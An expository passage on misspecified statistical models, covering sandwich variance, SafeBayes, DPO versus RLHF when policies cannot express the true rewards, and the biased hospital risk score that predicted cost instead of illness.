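For any fixed σ², the best line is the least-squares line. The best σ² is then that line's squared-error risk. The true noise variance is 0.09 for both analysts, but the first analyst's estimate converges to 0.096 and the second's to 0.179 because each estimate includes the line's misfit as well as the noise.

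An estimate from a wrong model can still converge to the true value of the quantity of interest. For example, if an analyst estimates a mean by maximum likelihood under a normal model with the wrong variance, the estimate converges to the true mean. White stresses that the limit may or may not equal a particular parameter of interest, and that the standard significance tests are invalid either way.

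### The sandwich variance

The standard tests fail because they use the wrong variance for the estimate. Let θ* be the pseudo-true parameter, and let H and C be the curvature and the gradient covariance from Takeuchi's correction. The average gradient over the sample is zero at the estimate θ̂, and near θ* the gradient is almost linear, so

0 ≈ (average gradient at θ*) + H(θ̂ − θ*)

The average gradient at θ* has variance C/n. Solving for θ̂ − θ* gives

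Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n

People call this the sandwich variance because C sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, C equals H and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹/n. In the earlier example of a mean with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, the usual formula gives 1/n, while the sandwich formula gives the correct 4/n.

The sandwich also accounts for variation due to the random inputs, which a theory that treats the inputs as fixed leaves out. If y were x² with no noise, the slope of a line fitted to 100 random inputs between 0 and 1 would still vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, because each sample would fall on different parts of the curve.

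Buja and colleagues compare the two formulas on data about homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the share of industrial land, the standard error rises from 0.32 with the usual formula to 0.59 with the sandwich, so an effect that looked clear at 2.8 standard errors from zero becomes unconvincing at 1.5. For median income, the standard error falls from 0.19 to 0.11. But the sandwich is less precise than the usual formula when the model is correct, and a few extreme cases can distort it badly.

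### Is the nearest wrong model worth estimating?

The statistician David Freedman doubted that any of this helped much. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2006, reprinted 2012), he argued that the usual standard errors are nearly correct when the model is nearly correct, and that when the model is badly wrong, there is no clear reason to "care about the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

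The two analysts illustrate both halves of his argument. The sandwich raises the standard error of the slope by less than 2% for the first, whose curve is almost straight, and by 13% for the second. But the second analyst has a bigger problem if the question is how much y rises when x rises by one unit. The answer ranges from 1 to 3 depending on where x starts, and a standard error for the slope estimate of 2 doesn't convey that range.

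Buja and colleagues reply that analysts will inevitably use flawed models, sometimes because they don't notice a flaw and sometimes because a simple model is easier to understand. They consider it legitimate to estimate the best approximation, provided that people interpret it as an approximation and acknowledge that it depends on the inputs. They propose reading a slope as an average of the slopes between pairs of data points. Between two points x and x′ on the curve, the slope is x + x′. Averaging this over all pairs, with more weight on pairs that are far apart, gives 1 on the first range and 2 on the second.

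Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, criticize the common alternative, in which analysts concede that all models are wrong but treat the results as useful anyway. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the approach from lines to any parametric regression on independent examples, but warns that some of the resulting quantities are not meaningful for some distributions. For example, if y = x² and the inputs ran from −1 to 1, the best slope would be 0. It would be an accurate average of the observed slopes, but it would hide how strongly y depends on x.

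The disagreement is about the purpose of the estimate. If the second analyst wants to predict y for new inputs between 0 and 2 and must use a line, 2x − 2/3 is the line she should estimate, and a correct standard error is useful. If she wants to know the law itself, or to predict outside that range, Freedman's objection holds.

### Beliefs that concentrate on the nearest wrong model

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior probability for each parameter value, multiplies it by the likelihood of the data, and normalizes the result to get a posterior probability. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that if none of the values is true, then under certain conditions the posterior probability concentrates, as the data grow, on the value or values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

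*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a coin example that shows how confident these beliefs can be. Someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time and considers the two equally likely. The true figure is 60%. If 100 flips produce 60 heads, the odds in favour of 80% are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. An 80% coin would hardly ever give so few heads, but the odds are this high because the posterior compares the two hypotheses only with each other.

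If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but the posterior still usually favours one of them strongly. After 1,000 flips, there is a 78% chance that the odds are at least a million to one in favour of one or the other.

A wrong model can also converge more slowly than a correct one. After 50 flips of the 60% coin, there is about a 10% chance that the 20% hypothesis is at least as probable as the 80% one. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, the chance would be about two in a million.

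### Easy data points that ruin a Bayesian regression

Theorems like Berk's need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is right. Grünwald and van Ommen ran experiments in which a seemingly harmless mistake about the noise had serious effects. Their 2014 paper gives the full design, and a shorter 2017 version explains the problem more clearly.

The analyst in these experiments has up to 50 inputs and doesn't know how many of them matter. She averages over linear regressions that use the first input, the first two, and so on, weighting each by its posterior probability. Every regression assumes that the noise has the same variance for all cases. There are two versions of the truth:

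- In the correct-model version, the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/40.
- In the wrong-model version, a coin flip decides each case. Half of the cases are "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero. The other half follow the same formula as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20.

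Both versions have an average noise variance of 1/40 and the same nearest model, which has four coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40. This model gives the correct average outcome for every input, so the approximation error under squared error is zero. The analyst's only mistake is assuming that the noise is equally large for every input.

Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian regression did very well in the correct-model version. In the wrong-model version, its squared error was about three times the lowest possible level for samples of up to about 100 cases, compared with 1.8 times for predicting zero every time. The posterior favoured regressions with far too many inputs and was overconfident about how well it would predict. With 100 available inputs instead of 50, the error took much longer to fall, though the extra inputs made almost no difference in the correct-model version.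 AIC and cross-validation over the number of inputs also had severe problems with these data.

The easy points, which lie exactly on the true line, do so much damage because they raise the likelihood of regressions with many coefficients. Such a regression can pass close to the noisy points, which makes its estimated noise variance small. A small variance gives the easy points a very high likelihood, since every regression that passes near zero there predicts them almost perfectly. For new inputs away from zero, the individual regressions disagree, so averaging them gives a wide spread of predictions. The average is therefore correctly confident about easy cases and uncertain about the rest, although no single regression in the model can express this.

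Under log loss (the negative log-likelihood of each new outcome), this average can do better than the best single regression, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. An earlier theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that Bayesian predictions have an average log loss close to, or below, that of the best single model, as they did in these experiments. But the analyst wanted low squared error and used log loss as a proxy for it. The same parameter values minimize both for a single regression, but an average of many regressions can have a low log loss and still have a high squared error.

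### A slower learning rate

Their repair is to make the posterior less responsive to the data, by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and η = 0 ignores the data. In a regression with a fixed set of inputs, lowering η below 1 has the same effect on the predictions as multiplying the ridge penalty by 1/η. The repair is therefore a form of shrinkage, and it is hard to choose how much to shrink.

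The obvious method is to choose the η whose averaged predictions have the lowest log loss. This fails, because it rewards the very averaging that caused the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm makes a small change:

1. Choose a grid of values for η.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and compute the posterior from the cases seen so far.
3. Score the next case by the average log loss of the individual regressions, each weighted by its posterior probability.
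4. Add up the scores and keep the η with the lowest total.

Suppose two equally probable regressions give the next outcome densities of 0.1 and 1.9. Their average density is 1, which has a log loss of 0. But their individual log losses are 2.30 and −0.64, which average 0.83. SafeBayes uses the second score, 0.83, so regressions that predict badly on their own can't compensate for each other. If the posterior is concentrated on similar regressions, the two scores are nearly equal and there is little reason to lower the learning rate.

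In the wrong-model version, SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes. It needed about twice as many cases to reach the same squared error as in the correct-model version, as one would expect when half of the cases carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than standard Bayes. In a ridge regression with all 50 inputs, it did better than standard Bayes because the prior had allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones.

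Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be nasty. The effect persists on a smaller scale when the easy points are slightly noisy too. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed standard Bayes on several real datasets. In their supplementary material, they acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot handle every kind of misspecification. It helps the posterior concentrate on the model nearest in KL divergence, which may not be the best one for the analyst's purpose. In linear regression, that model is the best for squared error but not necessarily for absolute error.

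### Which errors disappear

For each analyst, the table below separates the excess risk that remains with unlimited data from the estimation error, to leading order. The last row covers predictions from the first analyst's line on the second analyst's range.

| Line | Remains with unlimited data | Estimation error, n = 100 | Estimation error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and used on 0 to 1 | 0.0056 | 0.0019 | 0.00002 |
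| Fitted and used on 0 to 2 | 0.0889 | 0.0041 | 0.00004 |
| Fitted on 0 to 1, used on 0 to 2 | 0.6722 | 0.0079 | 0.00008 |

Estimation error vanishes in every row. The remaining error in the first two rows is all approximation error. In the last row, 0.0889 of the remaining error is approximation error, and the other 0.5833 arises because the line is the best fit for inputs between 0 and 1 rather than for the whole range from 0 to 2. More data between 0 and 1 would not reduce this second part, but data from the whole range would eliminate it.

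In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, all of the excess squared error was estimation error, because the model class contained the true regression function. With 50 or 100 input variables, this error eventually shrank as the sample grew, but much later than it would have with a correct noise assumption. Their results suggest, but do not prove, that with infinitely many input variables, standard Bayesian regression would never reach the squared error of the best model in its class.

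## Preference training when the model cannot represent the true rewards

The two analysts who fitted lines to the same curve got different slopes because they studied different inputs. Similarly, if a language model trained on people's preferences cannot represent the rewards behind them, the result of training depends on which responses the developers asked people to compare.

### From comparisons to rewards

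To collect preference data, developers show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and sets

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if its reward is higher by 2. The win rate depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it.

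The standard way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then adjust the language model, or policy, which gives each response a probability π(y). This second stage maximizes

E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy from which training starts, D is the KL divergence and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀.

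Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the solution to the second stage when π can be any distribution at all:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Every policy therefore implies a set of reward differences. DPO puts these into the Bradley-Terry formula and searches for the policy that makes the observed choices most likely. This is ERM with a logistic loss, and it needs no reinforcement learning.

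Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any set of rewards there is a policy that implies those rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. But developers can only use this policy if their network can represent it. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) describes the ideal case as a "tabular" model, in which training can change the probability of each response to each prompt independently. Real language models have billions of weights, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, so training cannot change all these probabilities independently.

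### The nearest rewards the policy can express

What does DPO do when no available policy implies the true rewards? Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between responses i and j, pᵢⱼ the true probability that i wins, and qᵢⱼ the probability that the policy implies. With exact win rates for every pair, DPO minimizes

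Σ nᵢⱼ D(pᵢⱼ‖qᵢⱼ)

This is White's convergence theorem applied to preferences. DPO finds the nearest rewards that the policy can express. If the policy can express the true rewards, every term can be zero and the weights nᵢⱼ don't matter. Otherwise, DPO reduces errors on common comparisons by allowing larger errors on rare ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the same for all methods that fit a Bradley-Terry model, including those that train a separate reward model, even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

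### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. There is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. We can subtract 1 from each and use 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter t and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to

(eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ, 1)

The base policy has t = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. Raising t shifts probability from response 2, the best one, to response 1. At t = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the expected reward falls to 0.367 + 2 × 0.301, or about 0.97, so good training should make t negative.

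The rewards this policy implies are β × (t, −t, 0), plus a constant. With β = 1, each kind of comparison calls for a different t:

| Comparison | True reward difference | First response wins | Difference the policy implies | t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | −1 | 27% | 2t | −0.5 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 73% | t | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 88% | −t | −2 |

People correctly judge response 1 better than response 3. But the policy can make response 1 more likely relative to response 3 only by raising t, which makes response 2 less likely. If most comparisons are between 1 and 3, this side effect adds little to the DPO loss, because response 2 hardly appears in the data.

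Gopalan and colleagues found that DPO sets t to 0.40 when the data contain 50 comparisons of response 1 against response 3 and five of each other pair. Response 1 then has a probability of 47% and response 2 has 21%, and the expected reward falls to about 0.90. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO sets t to −0.43, response 2 becomes the most likely at 48%, and the expected reward rises to 1.17. Training makes the policy worse than it was at the start when comparisons of 1 against 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others, or 65% of the total.

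Sampling noise plays no part in this. The calculation uses exact win rates and the exact minimum of the loss, so 60 million comparisons in the same proportions would also give t = 0.40. For the data dominated by 1 against 3, population risk and expected reward compare as follows:

| t | Population risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 (DPO) | 0.669 | 0.90 |
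| −0.50 | 0.793 | 1.20 |

The lowest risk any predictor could reach is 0.564, so the approximation error is 0.105. The conflict between predicting choices and earning reward arises from class misspecification, since the labels are accurate and a policy that could set all three probabilities freely would have no such conflict.

Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here if its reward model has learned the true rewards. Its second stage can always keep t = 0, which has an expected reward of 1 and incurs no penalty, so it cannot select a policy with a lower expected reward. With β = 1, it would choose t ≈ −1, which has an expected reward of 1.42.

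### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response to absorb whatever the policy cannot express. If the offsets were completely free, they could fit all the data without any change to t. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not affect the second stage of RLHF, at least for small changes to the base policy.

In the example, a small increase in t adds as much probability to response 1 as it removes from response 2, and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. An equal bonus for responses 1 and 2 thus cancels out, and a bonus for response 3 makes no difference. So the offsets for 1 and 2 must be equal, and the offset for 3 can be anything. AuxDPO can then match the true rewards exactly:

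(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first term on the right is what the policy implies at t = −0.5, and the second is the offset. Since every comparison now fits perfectly, the number of comparisons of each kind no longer matters. Gopalan and colleagues report t = −0.50 for both sets of comparisons.

For a general model, the rule is that the offsets δ(y) must satisfy

Σ π₀(y) δ(y) ∇log π₀(y) = 0

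averaged over prompts, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This rule comes from treating the expected reward as linear and the KL penalty as quadratic near the base policy, which is accurate only if β is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. In the example the approximation gives t = −1/(2β). At β = 10 this is −0.050, and the exact RLHF solution is −0.053. At β = 1, the value that reproduces the published DPO results, AuxDPO moves in the right direction but covers only about half the distance to the exact solution.

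### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, and compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, on two benchmarks. RewardBench v2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. They turned these questions into preference data by pairing the right answer with a wrong one. In one setting they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on both benchmarks.

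The main measure was how often the model rated the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and setting, though IPO did better than AuxDPO in at least one. The gaps were often largest after training on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench v2, the smallest model's accuracy then fell by 8% relative to the base model with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. The 8-billion-parameter model also had to generate answers to MMLU-Pro questions:

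| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The base model answered 25.4% correctly.

These gains are sizeable, but it is less clear that they come from correcting misspecification. The rule for the offsets gives one equation per trainable parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters has far more equations than the training data has responses. Unless the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, all the offsets must be zero to satisfy every equation, and AuxDPO then reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the rule only loosely, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. Some other effect of the offsets could explain part of the improvement.

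Another experiment fits their explanation better. When they trained only the last layer of a model, or a small set of added weights, AuxDPO had a substantial advantage over DPO, as we would expect if misspecification harms less flexible policies more. None of the language-model tests included two-stage RLHF, the method whose solution AuxDPO is meant to approximate.

### When the reward model is wrong too

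RLHF's advantage in the three-response example depends on a correct reward model. Suppose the reward model, like the policy, could express only multiples of (1, −1, 0). Trained on the data dominated by comparisons of response 1 with response 3, it would learn the rewards (0.4, −0.4, 0), and the second stage would then choose t = 0.40, as DPO does.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the general pattern for unlimited data and exact optimization:

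- If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO.
- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.
- If both are too limited and can express the same rewards, they tie.
- If both are too limited in different ways, either can win.

Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true rewards. They used an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. RLHF performed better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true rewards. DPO performed better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model.

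DPO can also have a larger estimation error than a reward model when both are correctly specified. A language model writes one token at a time, so a DPO policy has to learn how promising each unfinished response is, which can be more complicated than the reward for a finished one. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the first token's contribution to the reward. With n samples, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, but DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

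*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, about the base policy. Suppose the base policy is 100 times as likely to give the worse of two responses, the true reward difference is 1 and β is 1. DPO's ideal solution improves the better response's odds by a factor of e, so the worse response is still about 37 times as likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. But their own formula for the RLHF solution gives the same factor of 37, so the two methods still agree when the policy is unrestricted and the win rates are accurate. The example is better evidence against the objective that DPO and RLHF share, in which a bad base policy can outweigh the reward. Yang and colleagues' alternative adds constraints that favour the preferred response outright.

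### Preferences that no rewards can explain

So far people's choices have followed the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose instead that they prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each 60% of the time. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives every response the same reward and predicts a 50% preference in each comparison, with an excess risk of 0.020.

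The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. If response 1 beats response 2 in 73% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 equally often, the model implies that response 1 beats response 3 in 88%. If the true figure were 80%, the model would be wrong, even though everyone could agree on the ranking.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures with a quantity called triangle-curl. For any three responses, the log-odds that 1 beats 2, that 2 beats 3 and that 3 beats 1 sum to zero under the Bradley-Terry model, because the reward differences cancel. In the 60% cycle they sum to 1.22. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples.

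Their bound on DPO's excess risk has separate terms for the network's limited capacity, for triangle-curl and for the finite sample. A larger network shrinks only the first term and can increase the third. They also prove that if the true and predicted win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, any positive triangle-curl leaves some excess risk, however large the network is. A more flexible policy would remove the error in Gopalan and colleagues' example but not this one, though both are forms of class misspecification.

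Developers can make the Bradley-Terry model hold by design. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of how much more likely the winning source is to produce it than the losing source. This reward can fit the data perfectly, but it measures how the two sources differ, which may include differences people don't care about.

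## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A commercial risk score in American health care also predicted its label well, but the label was not what hospitals wanted to know.

Many US health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores.

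The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used each patient's age, sex and insurance claims from the previous year, which included diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

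The score was meant to find patients with complex health needs. Its training label was each patient's total medical spending over the next year.

### Equal costs, unequal health

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs but different amounts of illness:

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
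| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients. The difference in blood sugar alone implied about 30% higher mortality.

Cost is an imperfect measure of illness because spending depends on how much care people receive as well as on how sick they are. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

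Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty contributes, because poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care. They also suggest that race can affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of the health system. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

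To estimate how much the disparity mattered, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a better score could achieve, because the researchers used the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and never brought in a sick White patient from below the threshold.

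Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band at the same rates. The difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three new predictors in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race as an input. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each predictor by selecting the 3% of the remaining patients with the highest predicted values.

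These results fit into the accounting identity. Let R be the share of all costs that a selection misses, and let G be the share of all active chronic conditions that it misses. In percentage points:

| Label | R | G | R − min R | G − R | min R − min G | G − min G | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 83.5 | 89.5 | 0 | 6.0 | −1.7 | 4.3 | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 85.8 | 87.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −1.7 | 1.8 | 21.0% |
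| Chronic conditions | 87.9 | 85.2 | 4.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 | 0 | 26.7% |

(The minima are the best of these three predictors, not the best possible. Treating a point of cost as equal to a point of illness is a convention, which affects G − R and min R − min G but not the excess risk or the shortfall.)

The cost predictor has no excess risk here, so its whole shortfall of 4.3 percentage points comes from target misspecification. The patients selected by predicted health had 14.8% of all active conditions, 41% more than the 10.5% among those selected by predicted cost. The last column shows who bears the loss, which the total does not.

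The findings about the commercial score relate to different parts of the identity. Black and white patients with equal scores had similar costs, which suggests that adding race would hardly have improved the prediction of cost. This is evidence that the excess risk, R(f) − min R, was small in that respect, but it doesn't prove that it was zero. The gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions is part of G(f) − R(f), the harm that the cost label doesn't capture. The simulated rise to 46.5% relates to the shortfall on the left-hand side, because it compares the actual selection with one based on health.

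A news article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2019) identified the product as Optum's Impact Pro. A spokesman said its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This claim concerns the excess risk, and the study supports it.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of this improvement probably occurred because the new label includes health, but the test shows that the old label caused most of the disparity.

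Predicting cost made sense because insurance claims record costs reliably and saving money is one of the programs' aims. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. If saving money were the only aim, G might equal R, with no misspecification. But the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care.

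The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organizations that use such tools, that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the count understates the disparity. Ideally, the hospital would select the patients who would benefit most from the program, and they may not be the sickest.

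### Why more patients or a richer model would not have helped

Data on more patients would have reduced only the estimation error in predicting cost. The finite-class bound from the thousand classifiers would have become tighter, but it would still have applied to the population risk for cost. The disparity was still present in the manufacturer's dataset, which had about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's.

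The playbook contrasts this with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin. They performed poorly for Black patients, likely because their developers had calibrated them mostly on White patients. Blood oxygen was the right target, so better data could help. For the risk score, even a small number of health labels would have been more useful than millions more cost labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of the same three labels when each patient had all three.

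A richer model would have reduced approximation error for cost, but it could have made the selection worse. Suppose half of the patients with a certain set of diagnoses live near a clinic and half live far away. Both groups need $10,000 of care on average, but those nearby receive $11,000 and those far away receive $9,000. A model that ignores distance predicts $10,000 for everyone, which matches the average need in both groups. Adding distance makes the predictions more accurate for cost but puts them off by $1,000 from the average need in each group.

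Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version. Let Y be the true outcome, X the original inputs and A the best prediction of the proxy after adding a new input. Adding the input changes the mean squared error for Y by

E[Var(A | X)] − 2E[Cov(A, Y | X)]

The first term measures how much the new input changes the predictions, and the second measures how much those changes vary with the true outcome. If the proxy is the true outcome, the covariance equals the variance and the new input can never increase the error. In the clinic example, the variance is 1 (in units of $1,000 squared) and the covariance is 0, so the error rises by 1. Adding distance would improve the predictions of need only if the gap in need between the groups were more than half the gap in spending.

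They tested this on synthetic patient records modelled on the hospital's data, comparing a cost predictor with 150 inputs to a simpler one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic variables. At every program size they tried, the simpler predictor selected more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. But to drop the right inputs, a developer has to know something about how the labels arise.

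### What has changed since 2019

In his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms remained in use after the study. He also complained that developers often present cost predictions as predictions of "health needs", and argued that public insurance programs should require developers to be open about what their tools predict.

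*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of surveyed US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 57% checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% a year earlier. Such checks would have caught the problem with the 2019 score only if they compared scores with patients' health, because the score would have passed a check against recorded costs.

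A 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits discrimination through such tools. It also requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics. This duty would probably cover the 2019 score because it used age and sex, although it did not use race.

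According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), another rule, from late 2023, required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool, including its training data and fairness testing. In January 2026 the government proposed a change that ONC, the federal health-technology office, describes in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* as fully removing these "model card" requirements.

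### Surrogate losses with a proven link

Learning theory does have some results about minimizing one quantity to lower another. Each depends on an assumption that links the two.

The best-known results concern surrogate losses, such as logistic loss, which stand in for the error rate. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows what a low surrogate loss guarantees about the error rate. Its argument is easiest to follow for squared loss.

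Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be expensive next year and codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. For a type of patient with probability p of being expensive, the output that minimizes expected squared loss is 2p − 1. Any other output α adds (α − (2p − 1))² to the loss. If p is 70%, the best output is 0.4. An output that classifies these patients as "no" has to be negative, so it adds more than 0.4², or 0.16. It also raises the error rate for these patients from 30% to 70%, an increase of 0.4, which is the square root of 0.16. Averaging over all types of patient gives

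excess error rate ≤ √(excess squared loss)

The guarantee is stronger for the hinge loss used in support vector machines, because the excess error rate is at most the excess loss itself. Bartlett and his co-authors call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever p is not exactly 50%, outputs with the wrong sign have a higher expected loss than the best output. Calibration makes such guarantees possible, and they hold for any distribution of patients.

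But both losses in the theorem use the same label. The theorem would justify using squared loss to predict which patients will be expensive, but not using those predictions to identify which patients are sick.

The hospital was only choosing the top few percent of patients, so it could have used cost in place of illness as long as expected illness always rose with expected cost. Ranking patients by either would then have given the same order. The study shows that this condition, though weaker than requiring cost to equal illness, also failed, since Black and White patients with similar expected costs had different expected numbers of chronic conditions.

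### Labels with known error rates

Wrong labels are also manageable if someone knows how they go wrong. Suppose that 20% of sick patients have no diagnosis on record, that 5% of healthy patients have a mistaken one, and that these rates are the same for every kind of patient. If a share q of some group is sick, the share with a recorded diagnosis is

0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.75q

So if 35% of the group have a diagnosis, the true share is (0.35 − 0.05)/0.75, or 40%.

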